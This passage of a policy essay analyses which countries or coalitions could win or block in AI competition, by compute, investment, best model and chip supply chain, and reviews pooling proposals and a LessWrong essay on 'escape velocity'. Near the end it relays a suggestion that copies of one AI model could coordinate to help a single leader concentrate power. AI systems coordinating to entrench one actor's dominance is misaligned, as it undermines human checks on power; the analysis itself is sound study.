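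Measuring power by supply-chain position gives a very different result. Suppose a coalition wins if it can keep making the most advanced AI chips. The United States supplies design software and the light sources for EUV machines, the Netherlands assembles the machines, and Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory. The group of other middle powers also has a position, because Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive coatings that EUV printing needs and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors inside the machines. If each of these inputs is irreplaceable, a coalition can win only if it includes all six countries, with or without China.

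| Measure | Wins alone | Can block alone | Winning coalitions | Blocking coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted compute | United States | United States | 64 | 64 |
| Private investment | United States | United States | 64 | 64 |
| Best model | United States | United States | 64 | 64 |
| Supply-chain position | No one | Everyone except China | 2 | 126 |

The last row is too strict because it treats South Korea as irreplaceable, although Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory. If South Korea is counted as replaceable, four coalitions win and 124 can block. The strict version is still a reasonable guide to the near future, because replacement capacity takes years to build. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that advanced wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been in tight supply since 2023, so other suppliers have little spare capacity.

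China's place in the row depends on where we say the supply chain begins. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the usual emphasis in comparisons of AI power overstates US strength, and recommends including raw materials, energy, communication networks and the devices people use. If chip production can't continue without Chinese rare earths, China can block alone and only a coalition of all seven can win.

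Trade figures would not show these positions. The Asset cites an Allianz Trade report in which China has 18 per cent of world trade in AI-related goods, Taiwan 12 per cent, Hong Kong 11 per cent, South Korea 6 per cent and Japan 3 per cent. Hong Kong's share is almost as large as Taiwan's because so many goods pass through it, but it makes no advanced chips.

Treating the other middle powers as one player is also questionable. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin allow a group to count as an individual only if it has solved its own collective action problem, which these states have not. This matters a great deal for plans to pool compute, but less for blocking through the supply chain, since Germany could do that without the rest of the group.

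### Would pooling let the middle powers block?

Three recent proposals would have states combine their resources for AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that democracies, including the United States, pool data-centre sites, electricity, capital markets and supply-chain strengths.

This coalition wins by hosted compute, but the United States would win alone, so its partners are all inessential. The partners currently have little compute to add. The paper estimates that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than Amazon's campus in Indiana, and it finds no major known concentration of working AI chips in South Korea, Italy or Australia.

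The paper focuses more on where companies will build next. In its financial model, the time needed to get a data centre running matters more than electricity prices or tax incentives. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, a greater loss than if its electricity price doubled. The same delay would move the United States from first to fifth in the paper's ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Partners would then be useful because they could host chips that the United States couldn't connect in time. By this measure, they would become essential only if the American share fell below half, and so far it is rising.

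The case that the coalition can block is stronger when power is measured by supply-chain position. If Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany all joined the United States, they could keep making advanced chips and withhold them from China, but the coalition would need every one of these countries.

The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues leaves out both the United States and China. Its "bridge powers" would pool compute, researchers and data to develop their own frontier models. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100e in known clusters, too few to outweigh even China, which had 231,000. The United States had 1,079,000. The European Union plans five new sites by 2027 with at least 100,000 chips each. Even if each chip were worth two and a half H100s, these would add 1.25 million H100e, about 7 per cent of the 17.1 million that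 Stanford HAI says the world already has.

A group doesn't have to outweigh the United States to train a good model. The blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the cluster for it $20.6 billion, while the EU has already committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure. These projections may be far too low. The blueprint advises caution and quotes Anthropic's chief executive as expecting runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2026. If the plan worked, members would have a model that no foreign company could take away from them. Under the maximum rule, they still couldn't block unless that model equalled the best American one.

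The blueprint acknowledges in its notes that sufficient computing power in practice means American-produced chips, so the United States could stop the project by refusing to sell them. The group's best response would be to use its members' own positions in the supply chain. If the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea were members, they could threaten to withhold machines, coatings and memory in return. The United States and the group would then be like A and C in the three-actor example, where each can block but neither can win alone. However, the blueprint proposes pooling only compute, talent and data, not supply-chain positions.

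At the United Nations on 22 September 2026, President Macron called for countries to pool computing power and investment. His proposal also leaves out the United States and China. The Brussels Times' *French President slams international inaction on Gaza* reports that he wants the members to build an advanced open-source model, and The Standard's *Macron urges world to choose UN over 'law of the jungle'* quotes him as saying that they would share it.

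This group would be the weakest of the three in the supply chain. GZERO Media lists India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states as invited, and none of them makes a part of advanced AI chips that other countries couldn't replace. The group couldn't match American investment either. GZERO Media cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe nearly $600 billion over ten years, while Live Trading News reports a projection that the five largest American cloud companies would spend $764 billion in 2026 alone.

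The best-model measure is more favourable to the group, because Macron wants to publish the model it builds. If that model equalled the best American one, no coalition could win by having a better model, and Washington couldn't withhold the capability from anyone with chips. China would also benefit, without contributing. But the group would have to match the frontier, and the best open models have been months behind it.

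### Whether actors that can block will combine

These counts show which groups could block if their members acted together, but many of them probably wouldn't. Each member may hope that another will take on the burden of opposing the leader. Many possible blockers also depend on the leader for weapons, chips or customers. Some have already taken sides. Hindustan Times' *How Nvidia, Huang fit into US-China AI race* describes Pax Silica, an American-led alliance launched in December 2025 partly to secure rare earths, and China's response, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A Dutch or Japanese government that wanted to restrain the United States would have to act against an ally.

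A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, replies that even bitter rivals will ally against a serious enough threat if they have enough time. Its main example is the alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. The essay argues that Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once their expansion slowed.

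On this view, the outcome depends mainly on whether one actor can reach "escape velocity", a level of power that sustains itself, before the others recognise the danger and respond. The essay predicts that a fast transition to superintelligence would leave the United States dominant, while a transition over decades would give China and the middle powers many chances to combine against it. It applies the same reasoning to companies, citing Meta's price cuts and a joint stand by large AI companies in favour of open models as early resistance to Anthropic, and argues that Anthropic's rivals together are still stronger than Anthropic. This evidence is weak, because Meta would have commercial reasons to cut prices even if no one feared Anthropic's dominance.

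A reader of the essay added that copies of one AI model, or models from one company, can probably coordinate better than people or models from different companies. If so, AI would do more to help a single leader grow and act as a unit than to help its opponents form a coalition.

The historical argument is sound but incomplete, because the wartime alliance also shows that such coalitions can form late. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany in August 1939 and changed sides only when Germany invaded it 22 months later. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing at its rate in the year to mid-2026, it would grow almost sixfold in 22 months, and most of the new chips have been going to the country the coalition would need to stop.
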